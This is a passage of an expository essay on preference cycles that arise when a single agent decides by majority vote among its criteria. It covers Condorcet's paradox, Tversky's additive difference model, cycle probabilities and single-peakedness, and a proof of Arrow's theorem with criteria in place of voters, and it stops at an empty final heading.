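# Majority Voting Among One Agent's Criteria: Preference Cycles and Arrow's Theorem Inside a Single Mind

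## The cycle that majority voting can produce inside one agent

An agent that uses majority voting among criteria compares two options at a time and chooses the one that is better on more criteria. The rule needs very little information, but with three or more options it can produce a preference cycle, in which the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The same pattern occurs in elections, where it is called Condorcet's paradox. The mathematician Kenneth May argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954) that it also arises in one person's preferences. The idea has since interested economists, psychologists, philosophers and, lately, researchers who study how AI systems choose.

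Take a person choosing among three flats, A, B and C, who cares about rent, quiet and the journey to work. She scores each flat from 1 to 3 on each of these, with 3 for the best:

| Flat | Rent | Quiet | Journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Flat A is the cheapest and the noisiest, B is the quietest and the farthest from work, and C is the nearest to work and the most expensive. When she compares them in pairs, A beats B by two criteria to one because it is cheaper and nearer, though B is quieter. B beats C by two to one because it is cheaper and quieter, though C is nearer. C beats A by two to one because it is quieter and nearer, though A is cheaper. Majority voting therefore ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A.

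Each of her three standards gives a consistent ranking of the flats. From best to worst, the order is A, B, C on rent; B, C, A on quiet; and C, A, B on the journey. The cycle appears only when she compares the flats in pairs and counts how many standards favour each one.

### The terms

A *criterion* is a standard by which an agent ranks options, and it plays the role of a voter in an election. The criteria here are rent, quiet and the journey, but a criterion could also be safety or a value that an agent has learned. A *profile* is the list of rankings, one per criterion, that a decision rule takes as input. The profile for the flats is ABC, BCA, CAB. Under *pairwise majority*, the agent prefers X to Y when more criteria rank X above Y than Y above X, and is indifferent when the counts are equal.

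An agent's preferences are *transitive* if, whenever it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z. They are *complete* if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An *ordering* is a complete and transitive ranking of the options that allows ties, and its transitivity covers ties as well: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. A *cycle* is a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start.

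Three options make three pairs, and if no pair ties there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of verdicts. Six of these are orderings, and the other two are the cycle in the example and its reverse, as Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko (2026) set out in *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox*. They also note that a cycle is a contradiction only if the relation is assumed to be transitive. Rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock, and this involves no contradiction because nobody assumes that "beats" is transitive in that game.

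"Better on more criteria than" is a relation like "beats" in that game. A is better on more criteria than B, B than C, and C than A, without contradiction. A problem arises when the agent treats "better on more criteria" as "better, all things considered", which most people take to be transitive.

### Why no number per option can represent a cycle

Economists usually describe an agent's preferences with a utility function, a rule u that gives every option a number such that the agent prefers X to Y exactly when u(X) > u(Y). The numbers need not measure pleasure or anything else, as long as they fall in the right order. To fit the flats they would have to satisfy

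u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A),

which makes u(A) greater than itself. No set of numbers does that, and changing the scale or adding decimal places is no help. Moscati (2004), in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, a history of the first laboratory work on preferences, recounts the use that May made of this little argument. If utility requires transitivity, then an experiment on transitivity is also an experiment on whether a utility function exists at all.

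Conversely, any ordering of finitely many options can be represented by a utility function. Let u(X) be the number of options, including X itself, that X is at least as good as. If the agent prefers X to Y, the options counted in u(X) include all those counted in u(Y), plus X itself, since Y is not at least as good as X. So u(X) is larger than u(Y).

Majority voting among an agent's criteria can produce preferences that no utility function fits, even without a cycle. Suppose an agent has only two criteria, which rank the options C, A, B and B, C, A from best to worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) uses this profile for a committee of two. A ties with B, and B ties with C, but C beats A on both criteria. No chain of strict preferences returns to its start. However, a utility function would have to give A the same value as B, and B the same value as C, so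 it could not rank C above A.

Where does the circularity come from, given that the scores themselves are ordinary numbers? Subtracting them along the loop makes it visible:

| Step | Rent | Quiet | Journey | Criteria for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | +1 | −2 | +1 | 2 to 1 |
| B minus C | +1 | +1 | −2 | 2 to 1 |
| C minus A | −2 | +1 | +1 | 2 to 1 |

Every column adds up to zero because the three steps return to the flat they started from. On rent, A gains a point over B, B gains a point over C, and the step from A to C loses both points. An agent that added up the differences could therefore never have cyclic preferences. Pairwise majority keeps only the sign of each difference, so a two-point loss counts as one criterion against, just as a one-point loss would. The rent column becomes plus, plus, minus, which no longer cancels.

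*How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 1988) catalogues situations in which sensible people might choose in circles. It places majority rule in a broader family of methods that compare options criterion by criterion, apply some function to each difference, and add up the results. Scoring each option separately and choosing the highest score guarantees transitivity. Comparing options directly does not guarantee it when the function distorts the differences, and majority rule distorts them severely by keeping only their signs.

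Pairwise majority uses only *ordinal* information, which specifies which option is better. *Cardinal* information also specifies by how much. If flat A were so cheap that it deserved 30 on rent instead of 3, all three verdicts would stay the same, and C would still beat A by two to one. The cycle therefore does not depend on the options being evenly matched overall, although in the original table they are, with six points each. An agent that went by totals would report a three-way tie. A tie is an ordering, and it leaves the agent free to take any of the three, whereas in the cycle each flat is strictly worse than some other. Bar-Hillel and Margalit still see a certain attraction in the cycle, because people often want grounds for their choice and a method that values all the options alike gives none. Majority comparison gives a reason for preferring one option in every pair, but those reasons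 do not combine into a reason for choosing one flat overall.

This agent therefore has no best option, because it prefers some other option to each one. It prefers C to A, A to B, and B to C.

### From electorates to one person's criteria

The cycle was first discovered in the study of elections. In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet showed, in *Essai sur L’Application de L’Analyse à la Probabilité des Décisions*, that a majority's preferences need not be transitive. The smallest example has three voters with the same rankings as the three criteria above, ABC, BCA and CAB. Each voter is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Nineteenth-century readers largely forgot the book, and voting theorists rediscovered it only in the second half of the twentieth century. It then came to be seen as the direct ancestor of the economist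 Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem, which concerns every way of combining rankings, not just majority rule.

May, who had trained in mathematical economics and taught at Carleton College in Minnesota, was among the first to review Arrow's book. At a meeting of the Econometric Society in Chicago in December 1952, he extended the voting paradox from electorates to individuals and presented a small classroom experiment. If one person's criteria take the place of the voters and conflict with one another, the paradox implies that the person's preferences can form a cycle. May concluded that utility theory, whether ordinal or cardinal, "cannot reflect, even to an approximation" the preferences that people have in many economic situations.

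No utility function can represent cyclic preferences, but logic alone doesn't show that people decide by counting criteria, or that they do so often enough to make cycles common. Those claims need evidence about how people choose.

Counting votes also serves a different purpose when the voters are criteria. Much of the case for one person, one vote rests on fairness to the people who lose an election and have to live with a result they didn't want. A criterion such as rent has no interests, so it can't be treated unfairly. If quiet and the journey outvote rent, the same person pays the higher rent and enjoys the quiet. There is also no equivalent of the voter who misstates her ranking to steer the outcome, because rent has no aims.

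This is why Bar-Hillel and Margalit justify the same rule differently in the two settings. A group adopts majority rule for ethical or political reasons, and may reasonably accept an occasional cycle to keep a fair procedure. An individual adopts it for convenience, and could instead do the harder work of deciding how much rent a quiet bedroom is worth. Bar-Hillel and Margalit add that a society can hardly be said to have preferences, so its cycles are evidence only about the voting rule. An individual may well have an underlying transitive preference, which majority rule approximates and sometimes distorts. They concede that they cannot find out anyone's preferences independently of that person's choices, so this suggestion is plausible but hard to test.

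Some cases fall between group and individual choice, and they help to show which difference matters. A panel of doctors voting on treatments for one patient decides as a group, but only the patient's welfare is at stake. Bar-Hillel and Margalit think that such a choice ought perhaps to meet the standards for an individual. A ruler who wants to impose whatever programme the subjects would have chosen decides alone, yet majority rule and its cycles seem as defensible there as in a vote among the subjects. Their closest parallel to the flats is a novice buying a computer on the advice of three consumer magazines, whose rankings of three models are ABC, BCA and CAB. The magazines have no stake in the purchase, and the buyer lacks the knowledge to weigh their reasons against one another. Following the majority is understandable when the buyer has only the rankings, but it produces the same cycle.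 A person's own criteria resemble the magazines and the doctors much more than they resemble an electorate.

### Verdicts on pairs, and the choice from all three

An agent's pairwise verdicts, whether or not they form a cycle, do not determine what the agent does when all three flats are available on the same afternoon.

One thing the agent might do is to keep applying the rule to pairs. It holds A, swaps it for C, swaps C for B, swaps B for A, and never stops. To stop it needs some extra instruction, and the usual one is to discard an option for good as soon as it loses a comparison. The outcome then depends on the *agenda*, the order in which the options come up for comparison:

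- If A meets B first, A survives, then loses to C. The agent takes C.
- If B meets C first, B survives, then loses to A. The agent takes A.
- If A meets C first, C survives, then loses to B. The agent takes B.

Whichever flat sits out the opening comparison wins. Anyone who controls the order of the viewings controls the choice, although the person choosing applies her own rule to her own criteria at every step. Arrow eventually rested his case for transitivity on this point, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts: a choice ought not to depend on the path that led to it. An agent with a cycle could also do something quite different with the full set. It could add up the scores, take the cheapest flat, or toss a coin. All of these are compatible with exactly the same cycle among the pairs. (A trader who offers one swap at a time, for a small fee each, can exploit the agent that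 goes on swapping.)

The choice from a larger set can also depart from a consistent pairwise ranking. Bar-Hillel and Margalit take an example from the statistician C. R. Blyth, who constructed running times for three runners. In two-person races, the first runner beats the others with probabilities of 0.56 and 0.51, and the second beats the third with a probability of about 0.62, so the pairwise results rank the runners consistently. When all three run together, however, their chances of winning are about 0.29, 0.33 and 0.38 respectively. Someone who bets on the likeliest winner should therefore back the first runner against either rival alone but the third runner in the full field.

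So an observer who sees only an agent's choices from the full set can learn little about whether its pairwise verdicts cycle. The person in the example might choose flat A whenever she sees all three, perhaps because she decides by rent when she is stuck. An observer can detect the cycle only by offering her the flats two at a time and comparing all three answers.

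## When a vote among criteria cycles and how often

The three flats cycle because a vote keeps the direction of each difference and drops its size. Other rules keep part of the size, and one formula covers voting, adding up scores and much of what lies between them. The psychologist Amos Tversky set it out as the additive difference model: Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, has the agent prefer X to Y when

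f(x₁ − y₁) + f(x₂ − y₂) + … + f(xₙ − yₙ) > 0,

where x₁ is X's score on the first criterion, y₁ is Y's, and so on for n criteria. The function f turns each difference in score into a contribution to the verdict. Tversky requires it to be continuous, to increase with the difference, and to satisfy f(−d) = −f(d), so that an advantage for X counts exactly as much as the matching disadvantage for Y. Each criterion may have its own f.

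If f is linear, so that f(d) = td for some positive weight t, the sum is X's weighted total minus Y's. The agent is then comparing totals, so its preferences are transitive. If f is the sign function, which gives +1 for any advantage, −1 for any disadvantage and 0 for a tie, the formula becomes pairwise majority. The sign function is not in Tversky's family, because it jumps at zero and is flat everywhere else, but functions in the family can approximate it arbitrarily closely.

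Tversky proved that with three or more criteria, the preferences are transitive for all possible options only if every f is linear. When all the criteria share one f, a short argument shows why. Choose A and B so that A is better by a on the first criterion, equal on the second and worse by a on the third. The contributions cancel and the agent is indifferent. Choose C so that B is equal to it on the first criterion, better by b on the second and worse by b on the third, which again gives indifference. Transitivity then requires indifference between A and C, which differ by a, b and −(a + b). So

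f(a) + f(b) = f(a + b)

for every a and b, and the only increasing functions with that property are linear ones. If the two sides differ for some a and b, the agent strictly prefers one of A and C to the other. Tiny changes to the scores can then break the two ties in whichever direction completes a cycle.

Exaggerating large differences also causes cycles. Let f(d) = d³ and return to the original flats, where A's advantages over B are +1, −2 and +1. The sum is 1 − 8 + 1 = −6, so B now beats A. By the same arithmetic, C beats B and A beats C, so the cycle runs in the opposite direction. The theorem rules out any distortion of size, and voting is an extreme case.

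### Two criteria and a threshold

When two criteria share the same f, applying f to the differences causes no cycles. The sum f(d₁) + f(d₂) is positive exactly when f(d₁) > f(−d₂), and since f is increasing, that holds exactly when d₁ + d₂ > 0. The agent's preferences are therefore the same as if it had simply added the differences. More generally, Tversky's condition for avoiding cycles with two criteria is that the two functions be identical apart from a change of unit.

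A threshold on one criterion breaks that condition. An employer might care most about intelligence but know that the test is imprecise, and so treat a gap of one point or less as a tie and decide on experience. Three applicants score 2, 3 and 4 on intelligence and 6, 4 and 2 on experience. The first beats the second and the second beats the third, both on experience, but the third beats the first on intelligence, by two points. Tversky, who used this rule to design his experiments on human choice, calls it a lexicographic semiorder and treats it as a limiting case of the same model.

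Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, trace such cycles to values that change with the comparison. Temkin holds that "better than" can fail to be transitive because an option's value may depend on what it is compared with. Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, replies that fixed values are enough to produce a cycle, since combining unchanging lists of scores by majority rule can do so. Muñoz also uses fixed scores to explain one of Temkin's own examples. Temkin was choosing between no fireplace, a fireplace for $800 and a better one for $300 more. Each step up seemed worth its price, yet $1,100 seemed too much for any fireplace. Fixed scores for cost and comfort reproduce this cycle if a large difference in cost decides the choice and a small one does not.

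Muñoz does not recommend majority rule as a principle of value. He calls it ridiculous to count an option as better overall when it is slightly better in two ways and vastly worse in a third, and he finds threshold rules far more plausible. That seems right. It also affects how seriously to take the problem, since an agent can reject voting and still have cycles.

Ranking options by their total scores cannot produce a cycle, but Tversky argued that comparing them criterion by criterion is easier. A difference in rent is in one unit, whereas the combined worth of a rent and a bedroom's quiet has no obvious unit. He also thought that the choice of method depends on how the options are presented. Voters will tend to score candidates separately if each one sets out a whole programme in turn, but if the campaign goes issue by issue, they will tend to compare the candidates on each issue and then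 combine the comparisons. Pirlot and Bouyssou study a wider class of models, which still compare options by criteria but do not require the criteria's contributions to be added. Many familiar rules for combining criteria belong to this class.

### Between adding and voting

In a case between the two extremes, C's score for the journey rises from 3 to 3.5, so that C is (1, 2, 3.5) while A stays at (3, 1, 2) and B at (2, 3, 1). The totals are now 6 for A, 6 for B and 6.5 for C. Majority voting still gives the cycle because the ranking on each criterion is unchanged.

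Let f(d) = tanh(bd), where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that is nearly a straight line close to zero and levels off at +1 and −1. The larger b is, the sooner f levels off, so increasing b moves the rule from almost addition to almost a vote.

| Comparison | Differences on rent, quiet, journey | Sum at b = 1 | Sum at b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | +1, −2, +1 | 0.7616 − 0.9640 + 0.7616 = +0.5592 | 0.09967 − 0.19738 + 0.09967 = +0.00196 |
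| B minus C | +1, +1, −2.5 | 0.7616 + 0.7616 − 0.9866 = +0.5366 | 0.09967 + 0.09967 − 0.24492 = −0.04558 |
| C minus A | −2, +1, +1.5 | −0.9640 + 0.7616 + 0.9051 = +0.7027 | −0.19738 + 0.09967 + 0.14889 = +0.05118 |

At b = 1 all three sums are positive, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. At b = 0.1 the sum for B and C is negative, so the agent ranks C over A over B. The result changes because C leads B by 2.5 points on the journey. At b = 1 that gap counts only 1.3 times as much as a one-point gap, so the two one-point gaps in B's favour outweigh it. At b = 0.1 it counts almost 2.5 times as much and outweighs them. The result for B and C changes when b is about 0.4, while the other two are the same for every positive b.

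A nearly linear f removes the cycle for these flats, but the theorem still applies. With C's journey score back at 3, the three flats cycle even at b = 0.1, each beating the next by 0.00196. They cycle at every positive b, because 2 × tanh(b) is always larger than tanh(2b). The original flats have equal totals, so even the smallest distortion decides between them, whereas half a point in C's favour breaks the cycle when the distortion is mild. As f approaches a straight line, cycles survive only among options whose totals are closer and closer together. Tversky warned that an experimenter who does not know the shape of f may find it very hard to locate options that reveal a cycle.

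### How much support a cycle can have

When a vote cycles through k options, X₁ beats X₂, X₂ beats X₃, and so on until Xₖ beats X₁. Each criterion's ranking can agree with at most k − 1 of these k verdicts, because agreeing with all of them would put X₁ above itself.

Now give the criteria weights that sum to 1, and let the support for a link be the total weight of the criteria that agree with it. Add up the support over all k links. Each criterion's weight enters the sum at most k − 1 times, so the sum is at most k − 1, and the average support per link is at most (k − 1)/k. In a cycle of three, some link therefore has support of two-thirds or less. In a cycle of four the figure is three-quarters. (An agent that acted only on support above two-thirds could never cycle over three options, though supermajority rules like this have costs of their own.)

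An agent with two equal criteria can never have a strict cycle under majority voting, though it can have the broken chain of ties described earlier. If neither criterion ranks any options level, X beats Y only when both criteria prefer X, so every link in a cycle would need full support, which the bound rules out. If ties are allowed, X can also beat Y when one criterion prefers X and the other ranks them level, but neither criterion can oppose a link. Each option in the cycle would then rank no higher than the one before it on either criterion, and lower on at least one, so the cycle could not return to its first option.

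With four equal criteria and no ties within them, a majority means at least three out of four, or 75 per cent. In any cycle over three options, at least one majority must be two-thirds or less, so four such criteria cannot cycle over three options. They can cycle over four. If they rank the options ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, then A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by three to one. Three-quarters is the largest majority that every link in a four-option cycle can have.

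If one criterion has more than half of the weight, it decides every pair on which it has a preference. The agent then copies that criterion's ranking, and a cycle can arise only among options it ranks level. If every criterion has less than half, unequal weights may make no difference to the verdicts. With three criteria weighted 49, 49 and 2 per cent, any two outweigh the third, so the verdicts are the same as in an equal vote. Likewise, a person who doubles the weight of rent from 20 to 40 per cent, leaving 30 each for quiet and the journey, changes none of the verdicts about the flats.

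An exact test for cycles among three options also exists, essentially due to Feld and Grofman (1986), in *Partial single-peakedness*. A criterion that ranks the options ABC and one that ranks them CBA disagree on every pair, so they cancel. After all such opposites are removed, at most three kinds of ranking are left. The agent has a strict cycle exactly when those three are ABC, BCA and CAB, or their three reverses, and none of them has as many criteria as the other two together. For example, if five criteria are left with ABC, two with BCA and two with CAB, the majority ranking is ABC, but if only three are left with ABC, there is a cycle.

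Zwicker (1991), in *The voters’ paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, traces the cycle back to the separate rankings. If a criterion ranks three options ABC, its differences round the loop from A to B, B to C and C back to A are +1, +1 and −2, which sum to zero. A vote counts only the direction of each difference, so they become +1, +1 and −1, which leaves +1 over, as with the rent column earlier. Zwicker calls this remainder spin. He shows that any set of majority margins splits in just one way into a part that runs evenly round the loop and a part that follows the differences in the options’ Borda counts, which award points for each first, second and third place.

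In a single ranking, the points always outweigh the spin, so there is no cycle. In the three rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, each option comes first once, second once and last once, so the points cancel and only the spins remain. The spins add up to 3, which gives a margin of 1 on each of the three links, so each flat beats the next by two votes to one.

### Random rankings

If an agent's three criteria each rank three options at random, a majority vote among them cycles with probability 1/18. Each criterion has six possible rankings, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. For the cycle A over B over C over A, at least two criteria must agree with each of the three links, which takes at least six agreements. A ranking can agree with at most two of the links, so each criterion must agree with exactly two, and the three rankings must be ABC, BCA and CAB in some order. There are six such orders,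 and six more for the reverse cycle, so 12 of the 216 profiles produce a cycle.

Embar and Zeilberger, in *Counting Condorcet*, extended this count to larger odd numbers of voters. The middle column below gives their counts as percentages, and the right-hand column gives the percentages when ABC, BCA and CAB are the only possible rankings.

| Number of criteria | All six rankings equally likely | Only ABC, BCA and CAB, equally likely |
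|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 22.2% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 37.0% |
| 7 | 7.5% | 48.0% |
| Limit | 8.8% | 100% |

In 1952 Guilbaud found an exact formula for the 8.8 per cent limit, 1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3). The figure converges quickly, reaching 8.7 per cent at 199 criteria.

Cycles become more likely as the number of options grows. Ten options contain 120 sets of three, and three criteria that rank options at random have a 1 in 18 chance of producing a cycle in each set, so an agent comparing ten options can expect between six and seven cyclic triples. Many of these cycles do no harm, because they lie among options that the agent would not choose anyway. Transitive outcomes also become a smaller share of all possible outcomes. Without ties, five options allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of pairwise verdicts, and only 120 of them are orderings. For options that vary continuously along several dimensions, the political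 scientist Richard McKelvey proved that a chain of majority comparisons can typically lead from any option to any other.

### Why random rankings mislead

Nobody's criteria are random, though, and political scientists have argued for decades over the same assumption, that all rankings are equally likely, because cycles seem to be rare in real elections. Feld and Grofman call it "simply an unreasonable assumption". Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, proved that for three options and a very large number of voters, any departure from equally likely rankings lowers the chance of a cycle or leaves it unchanged, provided that the population the voters come from does not itself have cyclic majorities. If even one pair of options has a clear majority in such a population, the chance of a cycle falls to zero as the number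 of voters grows.

Random rankings come in opposite pairs that nearly cancel, so a small group of voters with a shared outlook decides the result, and that outlook seldom contains a cycle. Embar and Zeilberger give figures for a mild lean toward one ranking, which has a probability of 3/8 while the other five have 1/8 each. The chance of a cycle is 1.7 per cent with 59 voters and 0.9 per cent with 79.

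But an agent choosing a flat may have only three criteria, which are too few for the cancellation to work. Under the same lean, three criteria produce a cycle 4.7 per cent of the time, not much less than the 5.6 per cent for random rankings. Tsetlin and colleagues note that their result fails for small numbers of voters. In their counterexample, slightly over half the population has the ranking ABC, and the rest is split equally between BCA and CAB. A very large electorate drawn from that population would almost never cycle, but three criteria drawn from it would do so nearly 19 per cent of the time.

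A single agent's criteria are often correlated. Low rent tends to go with low heating bills, and a short journey to work with a short journey to the shops. If any two of three criteria rank the options identically, they form a majority on every pair, so their shared ranking is the result and there is no cycle. Criteria that rank many options as tied can also reduce the risk of a cycle. Tsetlin and colleagues cite simulations with 1,000,001 voters and three candidates in which allowing ties cut the frequency of cycles from 8.8 to 5.6 per cent.

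Cycles are more common, however, among the options people seriously consider. People seldom deliberate over a flat that is more expensive, noisier and farther away than another on the list. They cross it off, and each remaining flat has some advantage over every other. Of the 216 profiles, 114 contain an option that another beats on all three criteria, and none of these is cyclic. The 12 cyclic profiles are all among the other 102, a rate of 11.8 per cent, about twice the rate for all 216. Markets remove some of these options in advance, since a landlord whose flat is worse in every way has to lower the rent.

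Trade-offs make a cycle more likely only if they lead the criteria to rank the flats in at least three different ways. If rent conflicts with everything else, quiet and the journey rank the flats alike and together outvote rent. The worst case is in the right-hand column of the table, where each criterion has one of the three rotated rankings. The chance of a cycle is then 22 per cent with three criteria and rises towards certainty as criteria are added.

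The figures of 5.6 and 8.8 per cent are therefore benchmarks for an agent that votes among its criteria, not estimates of how often people or machines have cyclic preferences. The real rate depends on which options the agent considers and how its criteria are related. None of these figures is evidence about whether an agent votes at all.

### Criteria that lie along one line

Majority voting among criteria does not cycle when the rankings are *single-peaked*. This means that the options lie on one scale, and each criterion's ranking has a single best point and falls with distance from it on either side. Suppose a driver is choosing between 30, 50 and 70 miles an hour, and cares about time, safety and fuel. For time, 70 is best, then 50, then 30. For safety, the order is reversed. Suppose also that fuel consumption is lowest at 50 and lower at 30 than at 70. The criteria disagree about the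 best speed, but all three rankings are single-peaked.

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if the number of voters is odd and their rankings are all single-peaked along a common line, pairwise majority yields an ordering. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also showed that the winner is the median voter's peak, which has as many voters' peaks on one side as on the other. For the driver, the winner is 50, which beats 30 on time and fuel and 70 on safety and fuel, and 30 comes second because it beats 70 on safety and fuel.

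Three options are enough to see why. If the rankings are single-peaked, no criterion puts the middle option last. In the profile ABC, BCA, CAB, each option is last once, so a single-peaked profile must lack at least one of these rankings. The number of criteria must be odd because an even number can tie. The earlier profile of two criteria, CAB and BCA, is single-peaked along the line B, C, A, yet A ties B, B ties C, and C beats A.

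Feld and Grofman explain that there is also no cycle if some option is never ranked first, or if some option is never ranked in the middle. Dasgupta and Maskin (1998), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, give the exact condition for a large population in which no pair of options splits the vote evenly. For every three options, at least one of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB must be absent, and so must at least one of ACB, CBA and BAC. If all three rankings in either set are possible, some mixture of them produces a cycle.

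A majority vote can cycle even when all but one of the criteria have single-peaked rankings. In an example by Feld and Grofman with 101 criteria, 50 rank the options ABC, 50 rank them BCA and one ranks them CAB. Only the last ranking is not single-peaked along the line A, B, C, yet A beats B by 51 to 50, B beats C by 100 to 1 and C beats A by 51 to 50. This cycle requires the two large groups to be almost equal in size, and adding two criteria to either group would remove it.

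An agent's criteria are single-peaked mostly when the options differ in the amount of one thing, such as speed, dose, temperature or spending, and the criteria differ only over how much of it is best. With three options, criteria are also often single-peaked by chance. In 168 of the 216 profiles, some option is never ranked last, which makes the criteria single-peaked along a line with that option in the middle. A quarter of the remaining 48 profiles are cyclic. Single-peakedness by chance becomes rarer with more options. Feld and Grofman calculate that the share of all possible rankings that are single-peaked along a given line is 67 per cent for three options, 33 for four, 13 for five and 1 for seven. The flats differ in three separate respects, and each flat is the worst in one of them, so the criteria are not single-peaked along any line.

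## Arrow's theorem with criteria in place of voters

The person choosing a flat might look for a better way than voting to combine her three rankings, but Arrow's theorem limits what she can find. If there are at least three options and at least two criteria, no rule produces an ordering from every profile while respecting unanimity, satisfying independence of irrelevant alternatives and avoiding what Arrow called a dictator. Majority voting does not always produce an ordering, and any other rule must also fail at least one of these conditions.

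Arrow chose his conditions with voters in mind. In 1986 he and Hervé Raynaud applied the same framework to industrial decisions with several criteria, but some of the conditions change in character when one agent's criteria replace the voters.

### The conditions as demands on one mind

The rule must give a result for every profile the criteria could form, a condition called *unrestricted domain*. Three options have 13 orderings, counting those with ties, so three criteria can form 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles. Arrow imposed this condition because a society may need a procedure before it knows what its members want. Someone looking for a flat is in a similar position if she decides how to settle conflicts between rent and quiet before seeing any flats.

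Every result must also be an ordering. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had applied a property of individual choice to groups. That objection does not apply here, because the agent is an individual.

*Unanimity* requires the agent to prefer X to Y if every criterion ranks X above Y. This is hard to reject if the list of criteria is complete. If the flat-hunter takes a flat that is more expensive, noisier and farther away than another because it reminds her of her grandmother's, she has a fourth criterion that the list omits.

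*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires the agent's verdict on A and C to depend only on how the criteria rank A and C. Suppose the rent on flat B falls below A's, builders start work next door to B, and a station opens outside B. The ranking on rent changes from ABC to BAC, on quiet from BCA to CAB, and on the journey from CAB to BCA. A is still ahead of C on rent, and C is still ahead of A on quiet and the journey, so the agent's verdict on A and C must stay the same.

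A *dictator*, in Arrow's sense, is a criterion that prevails whenever it ranks one option strictly above another, whatever the other criteria favour. The others can affect the choice only when it ranks two options equally. Among criteria, dictatorship means strict priority rather than tyranny, as when someone always takes the cheapest flat and considers noise only if two rents are equal. That person would accept any amount of noise to save one pound a month.

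A criterion can also be a dictator under Arrow's definition without influencing the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a three-person committee that votes by majority, in which a man called Zelig always adopts the opinions of whoever sits nearest to him. Someone always shares his view, so it always prevails, and he counts as a dictator although he only follows. Likewise, a flat-hunter might decide by majority among rent, quiet and her friends' approval. If her friends always copy either her ranking on rent or her ranking on quiet, their approval is the dictator. An unrestricted domain excludes such cases because it includes profiles in which the friends disagree with both other criteria.

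### Why the conditions conflict

D'Antoni's *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (2024) proves the theorem by starting from the voting cycle. For any rule that satisfies unanimity and independence and has no dictator, it shows how to find a profile that produces a contradiction. The version below follows that argument for three options, with no ties in any criterion's ranking.

Suppose rent favours A over B, while quiet and the journey favour B over A. Suppose also that rent favours C over B, while quiet and the journey favour B over C. This leaves A and C open, so the criteria might all put C above A, or all put A above C:

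| | Rent | Quiet and the journey |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria put C above A | CAB | BCA |
| All criteria put A above C | ACB | BAC |

By unanimity, the agent prefers C to A in the top row and A to C in the bottom row. By independence, it ranks A against B the same way in both rows, and likewise B against C. If it preferred A to B and B to C, the top row would be a cycle. If it preferred B to A and C to B, the bottom row would be a cycle. If it ranked A and B as tied, transitivity would put C above B in the top row and below B in the bottom row, which independence rules out. A tie between B and C fails in the same way. So the agent either sides with rent against the other two criteria on both pairs or sides with the other two on both.

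The same argument works with the options in other roles, so if the agent follows rent over quiet and the journey on one pair of options, it does so on every pair where both oppose rent. The argument also works for any group of criteria opposed by all the others. A group is *decisive* if, on every pair of options, the agent follows it whenever its members agree and all the other criteria take the opposite side. However the criteria are divided into two groups, exactly one of the groups is decisive.

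If there are only two criteria, this completes the proof, because one of them wins every dispute.

Three criteria can divide in three ways, each of them one criterion against two. Each division has two possible winners, so only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules remain. Without any conditions there would be 6²¹⁶ rules, a number with 169 digits, since each of the 216 profiles could lead to any of six rankings. D'Antoni checks the eight one by one:

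| Rule | Number of rules of this kind | Rankings on rent, quiet and the journey that produce a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| The two always beat the one | 1 | ABC, BCA, CAB |
| The one always beats the two | 1 | ABC, BCA, CAB |
| Rent loses every dispute (or quiet does, or the journey) | 3 | CBA, BCA, CAB, if the loser is rent |
| Rent wins every dispute (or quiet does, or the journey) | 3 | None |

Only the rules that let one criterion decide every comparison remain. The rule under which rent loses every disagreement may seem the oddest, and its cycle is easy to check. Every criterion favours C over A, so C beats A. Rent and quiet favour B over A, and since rent must lose, A beats B. Rent and the journey favour C over B, so B beats C for the same reason.

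For larger numbers of criteria, take a decisive group that has no smaller decisive group inside it. It cannot include every criterion, because if all the criteria divide into two camps, one camp is decisive. Suppose it has two or more members. Split it into two parts, P and Q, and call the remaining criteria R. P is not decisive alone, so Q and R together are. Q is not decisive alone, so P and R together are. Now let P rank the options ABC, Q rank them CAB and R rank them BCA:

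- P and Q favour A over B, so A beats B.
- P and R favour B over C, so B beats C.
- Q and R favour C over A, so C beats A.

This is the cycle among the flats, with groups of criteria in place of single ones. The smallest decisive group must therefore be a single criterion. If that criterion were not a dictator, it would sometimes be overruled, so there would be another decisive group, D, that did not include it. Suppose the single criterion ranks the options CAB, D ranks them BCA, and any others rank them CBA. The overall ranking must then put A over B because the single criterion does, B over C because D does, and C over A because every criterion does. This is again a cycle, so the single criterion must be a dictator.

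If the agent has more than three options, then by independence it can consider any three without regard to the rest, and by the proof for three options, each trio has a dictator. Two trios that share a pair of options must have the same dictator, and a chain of such trios connects any two pairs, so the same criterion is the dictator for every trio.

Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, extend the proof to criteria that rank some options as tied. They also show that some profile produces a cycle through every option on the list. This is worse than a cycle among only three options, because the agent could still prefer a fourth option to all three.

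### How much this supports May

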